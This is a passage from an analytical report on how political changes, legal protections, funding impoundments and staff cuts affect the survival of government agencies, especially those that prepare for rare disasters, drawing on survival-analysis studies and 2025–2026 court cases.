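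If an agency has a 4% chance of being terminated each year under a friendly president, it has a 6.7% chance under an opposing one, an increase of about 67%. Over a four-year term, 85 of 100 such agencies would survive under a friendly president and 76 under an opposing one. The difference is real, but most agencies would survive a hostile term. The estimated increase is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 135%.

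War has a larger effect because Congress has often let wartime presidents rearrange the government. Many wartime terminations probably had little to do with hostility to the agency.

Party is a crude measure of who opposes an agency. Richard Nixon was president when Congress created OTA, so Lewis's method would count Bill Clinton as hostile to it, although Clinton's science adviser had run the office for 14 years. The method works better for the House, which Democrats controlled in 1972 and Republicans in 1995.

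Lewis therefore ran a second test that used estimates of politicians' ideology instead of party. An ideological change in the presidency well above the average raised the hazard of termination by 46% compared with one well below it. A comparable difference in the House raised it by only 4%. Democrats held the House continuously from 1955 to 1994, so the data contain few changes of majority.

### A complete change of control

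An agency should be in the most danger if its creators held the presidency and Congress and their opponents now hold both. Lewis reports that this raises the hazard of termination by 236%.

He seems to have reached this figure by adding the percentage effects of the separate circumstances. In a Cox model those effects multiply, which gives a hazard 4.9 times as high. Both figures compare the agency with one under divided government, where the presidency and the House are still held by the same parties as when the agency began. For an agency that began under unified government, a more natural comparison is between full control by its own party and full control by the other. The hazard is then about 2.8 times as high under the other party, by Lewis's coefficients. If it was 4% a year under the agency's own party, it would be about 11% under the other. After two years, 79 of 100 such agencies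 would be left under the other party, compared with 92 under their own.

Lewis had very little history from which to estimate how much a complete change of party control adds to the effect of a new president alone. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress only in 1953 and 1954. The estimate therefore depends on agencies Democrats created before then, and on agencies created in those two years that later came under full Democratic control. When Lewis repeated the analysis on the 247 agencies with suitable budget figures, the extra effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. It is reasonable to believe that a complete change of control is worse for an agency than a new president alone, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

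After the 1953 change of party, Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which made forecasts, and gave its functions to two other agencies. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi that touched on race. Most Southern conservatives in Congress were Democrats, so opposition to the bureau did not follow party lines neatly. The bureau was created before 1946, so it is not in Lewis's data.

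Agencies also end for reasons other than a change of party. Of the 63 New Deal organizations, 47 had ended by 2007, and Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of those. More than half of the 63 were gone within 12 years, before Republicans had won back either the presidency or Congress. Some had finished their job. The eight that provided relief during the Depression lasted eight years on average. Ronald Reagan, who promised to cut the bureaucracy, abolished none of the New Deal organizations.

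### Closing agencies that fail

Politicians may also close an agency because it does its job badly. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how a politician would make that decision.

The politician in the model knows how often the average agency fails at its task or acts against the politician's wishes, but not how often this particular one will. Both kinds of event are rare, and the model treats them as Poisson processes, in which events happen at random, at a fixed average rate. If an agency has λ failures a year on average, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt).

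A few years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that an agency is good. If a good agency fails once every ten years on average and a bad one fails once every five, the good agency has a 61% chance of getting through its first five years without a failure, and the bad one has a 37% chance. A politician who initially thought the two equally likely should still believe, after five years without a failure, that there is a 38% chance the agency is bad.

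In the model, the politician keeps a running total of the losses an agency has caused and subtracts what an average agency would have caused by the same age. The politician closes the agency once the difference passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closure, because closing an agency is nearly impossible to reverse and waiting may bring better evidence.

Under these assumptions, an agency's risk of termination starts near zero because politicians don't yet know which agencies are bad. It rises as they identify the bad ones, then falls because most of those left are good. This contradicts an older theory from the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that an agency is in most danger at birth and becomes steadily safer as it gains supporters.

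Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies and a few others that did not belong there. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The risk of termination started low, peaked when agencies were about five years old, and then mostly declined. It rose again at 28 years, perhaps only because so few agencies had reached that age. In models that allowed for other influences, the peak came between five and 12 years.

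They also found that politicians closed fewer agencies when the budget deficit was large, even though politicians usually say they are closing an agency to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, relocation and sometimes other spending to win votes. Congress provided $3.6 million to close OTA, about a sixth of its normal annual cost.

The age pattern fits the model, but changes of party could also have produced it. An agency's creators usually stay in power for its first few years, which protects it. It loses that protection when they lose an election, but if it survives the change, it may gradually win new supporters. Carpenter and Lewis still found a peak after controlling for changes of party, which suggests that these changes don't fully explain the pattern. They did not test the model's most direct prediction, that closures come soon after visible failures.

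The cases in the earlier sections do not fit that prediction well. OTA was 23 years old when it closed, and even the senator who led the effort to close it praised its work. FEMA failed publicly in 1992 and 2005, and Congress kept it both times. In the model, a politician can only keep an agency unchanged or close it, but Congress reformed FEMA after Hurricane Katrina.

Politicians can also agree that an agency has failed but disagree about what to do. Lewis describes a scandal in 1950 and 1951 over outside influence on loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties accepted that something was wrong, but Democrats wanted to put the corporation under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

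### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

Britain's executive agencies, which provide services for government departments, have official targets, so they allow a more direct test of whether performance affects an agency's survival. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers these agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than agencies that met them, and the replacements did not perform any better.

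This finding weakens the hope that good work will protect an agency. It does not refute Carpenter and Lewis, though, because the politician in their model reacts to rare public failures, and an agency can meet its routine targets for years before one occurs. Routine targets may be an especially poor guide to the readiness of a body that prepares for disasters, since it can hold every planned exercise on time and still be unready for a real emergency.

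Greasley and Hanretty studied a different group, which included regulators and advisory bodies but not executive agencies. They expected politics to matter more in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a majority in Parliament faces no president who can veto its laws. They measured how far each government's policy was from that of the government that created the agency. The effect of this distance on the hazard of termination was almost exactly zero.

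At average levels of public debt, a typical shift to the right in government raised an agency's hazard of termination by 19%, whichever party had created the agency. The agency's purpose mattered more. Regulators had about half the hazard of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies set up to provide expertise also seemed a little safer than the representative ones, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

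The governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, so this period is a limited test of how a new party treats agencies. Ministers change much more often, and a new minister from the same party may also want to replace a predecessor's work. Public Health England, whose job included preparing for epidemics, opened under a Conservative-led government in 2013, and a Conservative government announced its closure in 2020. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, later named it among the bodies that ministers had scrapped without properly understanding what they did, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*.

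Presidents of both parties also abolished the American pandemic posts. Lewis's figures do not capture this kind of risk well, because Lewis counts a new president from the same party as friendly.

Individual terminations often have several causes. The Conservatives set up Britain's Office of the National Lottery in the early 1990s. In 1997 a parliamentary committee criticized its director, who resigned early the next year after a libel case between two companies that had competed to run the lottery. Labour was in power by then, and in April 1998 it announced that a new commission would replace the office. A statistical model that includes the change of party will probably miss the libel case.

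### What the counts leave out

Lewis excluded advisory commissions, educational and research institutions, and offices too small to appear in the government manual. Many bodies that study rare disasters fall into one of these groups. The National Security Council's pandemic directorate would almost certainly have been too small to include. OTA is in the data even though it mainly gave advice and Lewis's definition of an agency excludes congressional bodies like it.

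Advisory bodies are probably less secure than the agencies Lewis studied. Greasley and Hanretty found that British bodies with executive powers had a 46% lower hazard of termination than advisory ones. Civil Service World reports that the Institute for Government counted 500 advisory bodies in 2010 and just over 100 about 12 years later. An average hazard of 3.9% a year therefore probably understates the risk to a small office that can only give advice.

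The data also stop in 1997. Republicans have since held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2003–2006, 2017–2018 and 2025–2026, so a study extended to the present would have much more evidence about complete changes of control.

But even with newer data, Lewis's method would miss most of what happened to FEMA and the pandemic office, because it would count both as surviving. FEMA lost its independence and later many of its staff, and the pandemic office's staff left. Democrats held the presidency and Congress when FEMA began in 1979 and when Congress created the pandemic office in 2022. Both later faced a Republican president and Congress, the situation Lewis found most dangerous for agencies.

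Carpenter and Lewis knew that budget cuts could leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still existed in law. They did not count such cases, partly because they thought them rare and partly because these cuts often come before a formal closure. That choice may have been sensible for the period they studied, but it is harder to defend after what happened to the pandemic office and some CDC programs.

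Governments can also reorganize an agency to regain control over it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo protections their predecessors built in. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British agencies may adapt to new ministers just enough to avoid closure. Either way, an agency can survive while its work changes substantially.

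The 67% increase under an opposing president probably understates how much a change of party threatens an agency's work. A president who can leave an office empty or persuade it to change course has less reason to ask Congress to abolish it. This matters most for agencies created by statute, whose lower hazard in Lewis's data partly reflects how hard it is to repeal a law.

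## Which legal protections lengthened agencies' lives and which still hold

Politicians who create an agency know they may lose the next election, so many add legal protections, such as fixed terms for the agency's leaders, to make it harder for their successors to close it or change its work. Agencies with these protections have tended to live longer. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down one of the main protections, and since 2025 the White House has tested several others.

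### Why politicians protect agencies

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe argued that a majority protects its agencies because it fears losing power. Interest groups give politicians less credit for a gain that may be lost after the next election, so the groups and the politicians both want gains to last.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a different explanation the same year. The House, the Senate and the president may fail to agree on a new policy even when all three prefer it to the existing one, because each suspects that another, especially the president, will later change it alone. A detailed law with required procedures makes such a change harder, so the three can risk a bargain.

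One objection to relying on legal protections is that the election that makes them necessary also brings in a majority that can repeal them, as Lewis (2004) points out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. The difficulty of passing laws in the United States helps the protections survive. But Lewis had already found that agencies end more often after a change of party, so this difficulty can't be the whole answer.

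Lewis replies that Congress usually doesn't want to close protected agencies. Closing an agency takes effort, so members tolerate one unless its policies are far from what they want. A president can shift an ordinary agency's policies that far by replacing its head or cutting its budget request. If the law prevents this, the agency stays closer to the views of the median member of Congress, the one in the middle of the political range. Agencies also protected from Congress tend to stay near the views of the Congress that created them. That is usually close enough for later Congresses to tolerate them, because the median member's views change much more slowly than those of successive presidents.

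As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and came to support a single department that he could direct.

Lewis could not measure how close each agency's policies were to what Congress wanted, so he assumed that protected agencies were closer. His evidence is indirect. Fixed terms barely make an agency harder to abolish, so if agencies with fixed terms still live longer, their policies may be the reason.

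### How much longer protected agencies lived

Lewis used nearly the same list of agencies as in his earlier study, those created from 1946 to 1997. This time he estimated how much each feature lengthened or shortened an agency's life. In his model, the chance that an agency still exists after t years is:

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Here ln t is the natural logarithm of the agency's age, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The parameter μ depends on the agency's features, and half of all agencies with a given μ end within e^μ years. The parameter σ describes how widely lifetimes vary, and Lewis estimated it at 1.39.

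With every other variable at zero, μ is 2.26 for an office created by executive action and 2.75 for one created by statute, which gives median lives of about 10 and 16 years. The statutory office has a 43% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 30% for the office created by executive action. The 43% comes from subtracting 2.75 from ln 20, which is about 3.00, and dividing by 1.39 to get 0.18. About 57% of the bell curve lies below that point and 43% lies above it.

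Lewis writes that creating an agency by statute raises its chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. That seems too high, because in his main model the increase cannot exceed 14 points at any age.

Each of the other features also adds to μ or subtracts from it, which multiplies the median life by some factor. The ranges below are based on Lewis's standard errors.

| Feature | Added to μ | Median life multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
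|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Party balance on a board | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Exemption from White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| A board or commission in charge | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

A party-balance rule limits how many board members may come from one party. Under budget review, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can change an agency's budget request before Congress sees it.

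The evidence for fixed terms is the weakest, since the range of estimates includes no effect. The estimate for party balance is based on only 23 agencies. Lewis also found a very large benefit for agencies that Congress had excluded from presidents' reorganization plans, but only one of those agencies ended, so the estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. That protection has mattered little since the 1980s, when presidents lost the power to submit such plans.

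Commissions' shorter lives are surprising because politicians often choose a commission to limit a president's control. Lewis suggests that commissions are easy targets because critics have long called them slow and inefficient. A commission whose members the president can dismiss at any time is also not very independent. When a commission also has fixed terms and party balance, the three effects add up to 0.90, which makes its median life about two and a half times that of an ordinary agency.

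Regulators also lasted longer than other agencies. A regulator had about a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Most bodies that study or prepare for rare disasters are not regulators.

### The formula and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA by statute, and OTA was exempt from White House budget review because it was part of the legislative branch. Its μ is therefore 2.26 + 0.49 + 1.41 = 4.16, which gives a median life of about 64 years, but OTA lasted only 23 years.

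The formula implies that about 23% of such agencies would end within 23 years, so the office's early end does not refute it. If the office's board of senators and representatives counts as a governing board, the median lifespan falls to about 32 years and the chance of ending within 23 years rises to 40%.

Exempting an agency's budget from White House control does not protect the agency from Congress. The office had such an exemption, but the members of Congress who wrote its budget closed it.

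Lewis's idea about the median member does not fit this case well either, since a majority of the House voted to keep the office and still lost.

The estimate for budget exemption is also a poor guide to a small advisory office. Lewis's exempt agencies include OTA and a few other congressional and judicial bodies, but more than half are government corporations such as Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Some exempt agencies earn their own income and can bypass the yearly appropriations process, but OTA could not.

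### Did the protections cause the long lives?

Well-supported agencies may simply receive better legal protections. If farmers or banks badly want an agency, Congress may give it fixed terms and a separate budget route, and the same supporters may later defend it. The agency would have lasted a long time even without these protections.

To address this objection, Lewis controlled for the kind of work each agency did and for whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when the agency began. In another version he compared agencies created in the same year, and the results changed little. But these checks don't explain why Congress protected one agency and not another that it created a few months later. Lewis also wanted to measure how strongly each agency's clients supported it, but had no way to do so.

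Boin and colleagues' study of 63 New Deal organizations is a useful check because one president and like-minded Congresses created them all. Those created by law lasted 37 years on average, and the others 23. After controlling for other differences, the researchers found no significant effect of creation by law, though with so few organizations they could easily have missed a moderate one.

They also found that some features helped only after a few years. Organizations with a board had a higher risk of termination until they were about six and a half years old, and a lower risk after that. Independence from any larger body was a disadvantage for about the first five and a half years and an advantage after that. Planned end dates, which 11 of the organizations had, made no significant difference. They concluded that there was "no silver bullet" and that designers should give an agency room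 to adapt.

Legal protections probably lengthen agencies' lives somewhat, but by less than the raw comparisons suggest. Lewis's estimates are for protections that presidents and courts mostly respected between 1946 and 1997, and several of those protections are weaker now.

### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A fixed term gives a board member little protection if the president can end it early, so Congress often allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

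Even then, fixed terms mainly delayed presidential control. Presidents took only about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through new appointments, according to research that Lewis cites.

In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf must be removable at will.

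The majority wrote that officials who are free of the president often end up in "increased subservience to congressional direction", and cited an article that Elena Kagan wrote before she became a justice. Lewis also connects protection from the president with closeness to Congress, but uses it to help explain why protected agencies last, while the majority saw it as a reason to remove the protection. Kagan joined the dissent, in which Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset well over a century of law and practice.

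The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar rules. Those rules now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling does not close any agency. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the protection and left the agency in place, so the greater danger is not closure but that a president will replace an agency's leaders and change its work.

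The justices did not fully define executive power, but they said it includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. They also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and they distinguished lawsuits from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore almost certainly protect the director of a revived OTA. It is much less clear whether it could do the same for the head of an expert body that only studies risks but belongs to a department or advises the president.

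Party-balance rules are still in force, but they are easier to get around. They do not normally require the president to appoint anyone from the opposing party, so a president who can fire that party's members at will can leave their seats empty.

Congress still has other tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require Senate approval for more officials, set procedures that an agency must follow, or require a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a board to act. It could also require more than a simple majority, so that a board needs at least one minority-party vote.

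These protections make it harder for a president's allies to misuse an agency, but they can also make it easier to stop the agency from working. A president can keep a board from acting by removing enough members to break its quorum without replacing them. A quorum rule may therefore do more harm than good for a body that should warn of danger or respond to it.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

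On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, and the government had asked the Court to let the removal take effect during the lawsuit.

The law lets a president remove a Federal Reserve governor "for cause". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the job, not just a wish for someone more agreeable. A governor must also receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, which Trump had not provided.

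The majority thought the protection was constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of full presidential control. Few other agencies have a similar precedent. An agency that prepares for pandemics or earthquakes would probably fail if it argued that it too needs freedom from short-term politics, because the majority relied on the history of central banking.

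*Cook* is also a ruling on an early request, and the lawsuit continues. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had settled more than it needed to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that ending the Federal Reserve's protection requires legislation (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

### Can a president refuse to spend an agency's money?

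Even an agency with a firm statute and an appropriation depends on the administration to release the money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after Richard Nixon refused to spend funds it had approved. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the administration must release the money.

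Used as intended, the Impoundment Control Act is a modest risk to an agency. In July 2025 Congress approved funding cancellations that Trump had requested, the first time since 1992 that a president had succeeded in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The act limits Senate debate on such bills, so a minority cannot filibuster them. This makes cancellation easier under unified government, but both houses still have to approve it.

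A "pocket rescission" avoids a vote in Congress. Most appropriations expire on September 30, the end of the fiscal year. If the president asks Congress to cancel funds in the last 45 days of the year and withholds them while Congress considers the request, the funds expire even if Congress does nothing. The administration used this tactic on $4.9 billion in foreign aid in late August 2025. It did so again with about $810 million on September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended.

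The administration argues that the act permits this because it sets no earlier deadline for a request. GAO concluded in 2018 that the act does not, though it acknowledges that its position has changed over the years. GAO has the better argument, because the administration's reading would let it use a power to hold money while Congress decides to cancel that money without Congress. No court has accepted the tactic on its merits, according to *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a report from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

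The administration has done better in disputes over who may sue. In August 2025 two of three appeals judges said that only GAO could sue under the act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The judges soon narrowed their opinion, and a lower court ordered the administration to release the foreign aid. But on September 26 the Supreme Court let $4 billion of it lapse. The justices said the government had shown enough, "at this early stage", to suggest that the act barred the aid groups' lawsuit, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ruling was not final, but the money was about to expire.

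GAO has never used its power to sue in these disputes, although it found more than half a dozen violations between January 2025 and October 2026. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, says GAO's acting head is wary of suing without clear support from Congress. The budget newsletter fedbudgetguy also lists an October report that the White House was considering OMB's deputy director to lead GAO. If appointed, that official might decide whether GAO sues over money that OMB withheld.

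States, housing groups and recipients of education grants that lost money in September 2026 are again challenging such losses in court, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). The states rely on the Constitution and other spending laws as well as the 1974 act. In the housing case, a judge paused the deadline for $56 million in grants, which at least kept that money from expiring during the case.

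Congress has tried to tighten the rules, with limited success. In January 2026 the Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions. Congress put dozens of smaller limits into that year's spending laws, but an OMB spokesperson said none of them reduced the president's spending powers. OMB can also delay money without canceling it. In March, a *Science* article listed by fedbudgetguy reported that OMB was slowing the routine release of funds to research agencies.

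The Institute of Museum and Library Services shows how withholding money can empty an agency created by statute. In March 2025 Trump ordered it to shrink as far as the law allowed. Three months later, GAO concluded in *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) that the institute had broken the 1974 act by withholding grants and other funds. The institute did not answer GAO's questions, so GAO relied on sworn testimony, court records and public spending data.

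As with the White House pandemic office, few outsiders could prove a loss if the government withheld money from a small office that only writes warnings or runs exercises. The law review article *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that appropriations law is often exempt from court review anyway.

### Money from outside the yearly budget

Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses could not cut off its money. The bureau's director decides how much to request, up to a limit. This arrangement avoids the yearly funding vote that ended OTA, but it gives a great deal of power to a director chosen by the president.

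In 2025 the bureau almost closed because its leadership adopted a policy of not requesting more money. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in September 2026 that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funds, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. The administration had already suspended the policy. A separate source of money therefore seems to protect an agency, as long as the law requires the agency's head to request it and someone can sue if the head refuses.

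### Staff cuts in court

Civil service law protects most career employees. A manager normally needs a reason to dismiss one and must follow set rules for layoffs. Employees in their first year or so are on probation and have fewer rights, which makes a new agency's staff easier to dismiss.

The administration tested these rules in early 2025 by dismissing tens of thousands of probationary workers. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that a district court found the government's personnel office had wrongfully fired 25,000 of them, and that in August 2026 the government asked an appeals court to reverse that finding, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck". By then, about a year and a half after the dismissals, many of the workers had presumably found other jobs.

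It also fired some career employees by citing only Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled that such a firing violated both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers*). Another appeals court had agreed in June to hear the question with all its judges (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). *Slaughter* left open how far the president's power to fire extends below the top officials. If it reached ordinary staff, a president could dismiss an office's experts as easily as its director.

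Courts have been less consistent about mass layoffs. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with planned layoffs across the government, and with nearly 1,400 at the Education Department, while lawsuits continued. Since then opponents have won several delays:

- In June 2026 an appeals court declined to approve immediately a plan to lay off about half of the consumer bureau's remaining staff. It sent the plan back to a lower court for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.
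- In September the administration settled with unions and withdrew a policy on mass layoffs during government shutdowns. It had sent notices to thousands of employees during the 43-day shutdown of 2025, as Heckman (2026) reports in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*.
- In October a judge stopped the Agriculture Department from moving about 2,600 employees or closing the affected offices while a lawsuit continues, according to Heckman (2026), in *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*.

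A government can also withdraw a policy before judges rule on it. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted a block on the administration's 2025 freeze of federal grants because OMB had canceled the memo behind the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. Withdrawing a policy this way leaves less precedent to stop a later administration from trying again.

Such cases help people who want to keep their jobs, but they do little when employees take a buyout, as many did at FEMA, or when nobody hires replacements, as at the White House pandemic office.

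### Protections at the end of 2026

| Feature | Threat it blocks | Case that tests it | Legal force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | A president abolishes the agency alone | FEMA, which Trump proposed to eliminate in 2025 | Strong against abolition, weak against emptying |
| Fixed term, with removal only for cause | A president fires leaders over policy | *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook* | Invalid for the FTC and probably for similar commissions; valid for the Federal Reserve; unsettled for bodies that only advise or investigate |
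| Party balance | One party fills every seat on a board | The FTC firings of 2025 | Still in force, but a president can leave the other party's seats empty |
| Exemption from White House budget review | The White House cuts an agency's request before Congress sees it | OTA | Still in some agencies' laws; no protection from Congress |
| Quorum and voting rules | A president's allies on a board act alone | No major test since *Slaughter* | Probably valid, but vacancies can stop the board from working |
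| Money from outside yearly appropriations | Congress refuses to fund the agency | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Fairly strong; a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the agency's head must request the money |
| Limits on withholding appropriated money | A president lets approved funds expire | The foreign aid of 2025 and the $810 million of 2026 | Still in force, but it is unclear who besides GAO can sue |
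| Civil service protection | A president dismisses career staff in large numbers | The "Article II" firings and the layoffs since 2025 | Still in force and often upheld by lower courts, but slow; no help against resignations or unfilled posts |
| Limits on what a department may take from an agency | A department head diverts its staff, money or tasks | FEMA under the 2006 act | Still in force, but with no specific penalty |

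## Who defends agencies that prevent rare disasters

Legal protections work best when someone is ready to use them, as states did when they sued over FEMA's canceled grants. An agency's *constituency* is a group that benefits from the agency and will act to keep it, for example by lobbying or suing. This excludes people who benefit from an agency but have never heard of it.

### Why prevention has few natural allies

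People seldom notice when prevention works. If a city stays dry behind a new flood wall, residents may at least credit the wall, but hardly anyone will remember an exercise that fixed a problem with hospital radios five years before an earthquake.

The benefits of prevention are also spread across many people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are hard to organize when each member has only a small stake, because every member can leave the work to the others. An office that slightly lowers the risk of a pandemic helps people not yet born and more than 300 million living Americans, none of whom has much reason to call a senator about it.

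A disaster can win these agencies support for a while, but public attention soon moves on. Congress created the pandemic office in December 2022, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, but by mid-2025 it had no staff.

This argument applies better to some kinds of prevention than to others. Construction companies like building levees, and fire departments like receiving grants for trucks. An office that only writes warnings or arranges meetings has much less to offer. OTA avoided taking sides, as Bimber observed, so few members of Congress would fight for it. FEMA built its reputation in the 1990s mostly by delivering help after disasters, which voters could see.

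### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters give presidents any reason to invest in prevention. They used data on American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before an election. They counted payments for lost crops and damaged homes as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. They then estimated this equation:

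vote for the president's party = county effect + year effect + b₁(damage) + b₂(relief) + b₃(preparedness) + b₄(previous vote)

The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same in a county, such as being on a coast. The year effect accounts for whatever affects the whole country, such as a recession. The results therefore depend on whether the president's party did better in counties where disaster spending had risen more than elsewhere. Each spending measure is ln(dollars per person + 1), which keeps a few huge sums from dominating the results.

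The estimate of b₂ was 0.454. If relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the measure rises by ln 11 − ln 2, or about 1.7, so the president's party gains about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but precise enough to make a reward as large as the one for relief very unlikely.

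Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, but not relief paid to governments for work such as clearing debris. They may therefore respond differently to relief and preparedness more because of who receives the money than because of when it is spent.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle (here, the three years before an election), so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. They put the total at about $15 per dollar after counting later cycles and allowing for interest and for projects wearing out. In the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

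The $15 figure is rough, since the standard error implies that the return in one cycle could be from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, the best project it turned down would probably return less. The value of preparing for something that happens once a century is also hard to estimate from twenty years of storms and floods. The study supports spending more on flood control, but it can't be used to estimate the value of an office that prepares for pandemics.

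### Do voters dislike prevention or just not hear about it?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the main challenge to Healy and Malhotra's study. It points out that they measured votes and never asked voters what they wanted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support fell only modestly after people read arguments for the other side, and a second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found strong support.

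People often support sensible-sounding things in surveys, and respondents to this one were told the difference between prevention and relief before being asked about them. But Gilens and colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

Both studies could be right, because voters may like prevention but rarely hear that a president has funded it, while television crews are already there when relief arrives. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give them little reason to publicize prevention.

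This is more encouraging than the idea that voters don't care, but it doesn't help an agency much in a budget fight. Most survey respondents who favored prevention probably could not name a federal office that works on it.

### A model in which voters punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a different explanation. In their account, fully rational voters knowingly re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention, because voters can't see a politician's motives and some politicians may use prevention projects to enrich themselves or their friends.

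An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose three-quarters of politicians are honest. An honest politician builds a flood wall only if the town needs one, which is true one time in five. A dishonest one always builds, because a friend owns the construction company. Voters can't tell whether the wall was necessary until a flood comes, perhaps decades later. The chance that a politician who builds a wall is honest is then:

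(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.375

A challenger with no record has a 75% chance of being honest, so voters should replace anyone who builds a wall. An honest politician who wants to be re-elected will expect this and not build the wall, even if the town needs it.

Relief is less open to this suspicion because voters can see the flooded houses. By the same reasoning, better-informed voters might not solve the problem, because they could fully understand the value of flood walls and still distrust the person proposing one.

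The survey evidence doesn't fit the model very well. Gilens and colleagues found that people did not consider the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief, and that they favored hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. People may trust a hypothetical governor more than a real one, but the model also seems to describe large construction contracts better than small expert offices. The pandemic office cost about $2 million a year, which left little opportunity for anyone to make much money from it.

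### Three science agencies in 1995

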